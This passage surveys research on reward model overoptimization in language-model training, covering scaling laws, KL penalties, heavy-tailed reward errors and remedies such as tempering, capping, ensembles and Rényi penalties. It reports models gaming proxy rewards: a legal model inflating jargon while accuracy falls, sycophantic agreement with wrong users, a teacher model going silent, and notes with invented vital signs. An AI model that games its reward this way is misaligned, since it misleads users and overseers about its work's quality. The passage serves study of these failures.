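Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall on GPT-3-style models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers using its "gold" scores and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

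The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL from the initial model, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they tolerated more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

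Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the model earned more proxy reward at a given KL, as the theory predicts, but its gold reward at that KL did not measurably improve. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping training early would have. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

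### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 answers and applied both best-of-n and the exponential tilt to that pool, which avoids error from training a policy.

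In their simplified model, true quality is normally distributed over the base model's answers with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats. The measured peak gains fitted √(log M) well and clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, however, plain log M fitted about equally well.

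Other results complicate the finding that a KL penalty only acts as early stopping. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that with an ordinary reward model, training with the penalty gave a much better policy than training without it. After the reward model was fine-tuned to stop overrating unfamiliar answers, the policy did better without the penalty. This supports the usual reason for the penalty, that it protects against errors in the reward.

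*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested runs that periodically replace the reference model with the latest trained model. Like repeated tilts, these replacements should only lower the effective β. Runs with and without them reached similar proxy rewards, but the true reward was significantly higher with them. The true reward can therefore depend on how training approaches the target distribution as well as on the target itself.

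Quality can fall substantially even when the KL is small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a legal-reasoning model during GRPO training. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL was still below 0.01. If that is an average per token, as GRPO software usually reports it, the total KL from the starting model over a 500-token answer would be up to about 4 nats. By the end of training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test set had fallen by 43 percentage points.

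Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) isolated the wrong-target failure in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. They limited the answers to the correct one and the user's so that they could compute the tilt exactly. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before tilting, and the exact tilted distribution at β = 0.25 was wrong 37.7% of the time.

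### Heavy-tailed errors

The proxy score is U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error, so exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). If V and X are independent over the base model's texts and the average of exp(X/β) is finite, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, so true quality is distributed exactly as it would be under a perfect reward. However, part of the KL divergence from the base model then comes from favoring texts with high error.

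A distribution of scores is heavy-tailed if the chance of a score above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, exp(s·x) · P(score > x) must grow without limit for every s > 0. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any positive KL limit, however small, some model has an average score above the target and a KL divergence to the base model below the limit.

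The proof takes three steps:

1. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of texts scoring above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions.
2. The average score rises by about c or more, because a share c/t of the texts now scores above t.
3. The KL is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(score > t)). For a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t rises.

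Suppose a text from the base model scores above t with probability 1/t³. Raising the total probability of texts that score above 10,000 to 0.001 increases the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.02 nats. Raising the total probability of texts that score above one million to 0.00001 gives the same increase with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Nearly all the output is unchanged, so if the high scores are errors and true quality is light-tailed, average quality stays at about the base model's level.

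In this case Z is infinite at every β, so p* does not exist. Capping the length makes Z finite, but the target may then put most of its probability on a few abnormal texts.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for ordinary model-written text were close to a normal distribution. Random tokens gave an ambiguous result for the larger model. They also searched for token sequences that score unusually well. Using the best sequence in 1% of answers would put a model 13 nats from its base model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and future reward models may behave differently.

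Light tails alone do not make a reward safe, since Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall anyway. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and quality are not independent in practice. Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can do harm. Suppose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and errors have standard deviation 2 for texts whose quality is within 1 of the average and are zero otherwise. Then the highest scores come almost entirely from middling texts with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores never raises average quality by more than 1.

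### Is closeness to the base model a safeguard?

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, question whether the KL penalty is a reliable safeguard. A base model only predicts what people would write. First-stage training makes the KL from people to the base model small, and the penalty keeps the KL from the trained model to the base model small. But KL does not obey the triangle inequality, so the KL from the trained model to people can still be infinite. This happens, for example, if people never do something, the base model does it one time in a thousand, and the trained model copies the base model.

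Their main theorem concerns how an ideal Bayesian predictor of human behaviour handles new situations. The predictor gives weight to every program that might generate the behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. Each program has a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and maximizes reward afterwards. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the variant has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight, and no data from before the event can distinguish the two. An agent can therefore switch to maximizing reward while adding at most Δ · log 2 nats of KL divergence from the predictor. For thirty bits, that is about 21 nats, however long the agent continues. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

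Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model, playing a teacher whose reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. They strictly limited the KL for a whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few silences, after which more silence was likely even under the base model. GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's conversations over the trained model's 89% of the time. Since exp(10) is about 22,000, Cohen and colleagues argue that the trained teacher is much further from real teachers than from the base model.

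The evidence for the theorem is partial. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal predictor is unrealistic and that their experiment doesn't show reward-maximizing behaviour to be simple in general. Language models also tend to continue any repeated pattern, which may explain the silence without Bayesian reasoning. A KL limit still provides some protection. If true quality is normally distributed over the base model's texts, the argument of Aouad and colleagues also works in reverse, so a budget of K nats can lower average quality by at most σ · √(2K). But at 10 nats that is about 4.5 standard deviations, and rare disasters don't follow a normal distribution. Cohen and colleagues also prove that limiting total variation instead would be worse, because the model would add probability only to reward-maximizing actions, even with a perfectly trusted base.

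One proposed remedy replaces π₀ with a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the human gives it. With high probability, a policy close to this predictor is at least as close to the human. The predictor's probabilities add to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Nobody has a practical way to compute such a predictor for language models.

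### Changing the target

Other remedies change the score or how it enters the target. The table shows some of them applied to the four-answer example at β = 0.25.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tilt | <0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Base probabilities squared | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Scores capped at 1 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
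| Average with a second grader who gives D 0 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Lower of the two graders' scores | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.33 | <0.01 | 0.98 |

**Tempering** raises π₀ to a power α before tilting. Squaring π₀ helps here because D is rare, but it would hurt if the mistake were on a common answer. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* fits α and the weight on the reward to 200 labelled examples. On multiple-choice science questions with an artificially unreliable reward, the fitted weight became negative once the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, so a high reward then counted against an answer.

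The same method can pool several models by adding their weighted log-probabilities. On school maths problems, pooling four small models raised the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B from 44% to 64%, but raised that of Phi-3.5, the strongest of the four, by only about two points. Each answer needed 20 to 200 drafts, and all four models scored each draft.

**Capping** works only if the cap is below the mistaken score, and it also removes real differences in reward above the cap. If D's true reward were 2, the cap would cut the average true reward from 1.85 to 1.08. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its rewards were capped.

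Averaging reward models takes more computation and fails when the models share a mistake. In a simplified case in *Temper and Tilt*, averaging ten equally good models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces error less than averaging two independent ones, and adding more correlated models never does better than those two. Dandapanthula and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

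**Changing the penalty** replaces the exponential tilt with a different function of the reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) limits the Rényi divergence, a relative of KL that penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. At order 2, the target is proportional to π₀(x) · (r(x) − t) for texts scoring above a threshold t, and zero for the rest. With t = 0, D gets 18% of the probability. If its mistaken score were 20 instead of 2, it would get 69%, while an exponential tilt at β = 1 would give it nearly all of the probability. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) notes that a closely related penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, has guarantees that KL lacks.

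Open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so Zhang and colleagues made the scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed, whereas under Rényi penalties it mostly rose and levelled off. Because the heavy tails were artificial, the benefit of Rényi penalties for normal training is less certain.

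**Correcting the score** requires labels on texts that expose its errors. Labels on the base model's samples rarely catch an error like D, for the same reason that importance sampling misses it. Dandapanthula and colleagues draw the texts to label from an "envelope" distribution, which gives each text a probability proportional to the highest probability it could have under any reward close to the current one. In the trivia experiment, 256 labels on base-model samples left the error rate above 33%, while 256 on envelope samples lowered it to 2.1%.

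They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes, correcting the judge with only eight labelled notes. When the judge was corrected on base-model notes, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When it was corrected on envelope notes, the figure was 1.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 1.6%. The reference labels came from another language model instead of physicians, so any mistakes that model shared with the judge would have gone uncorrected.
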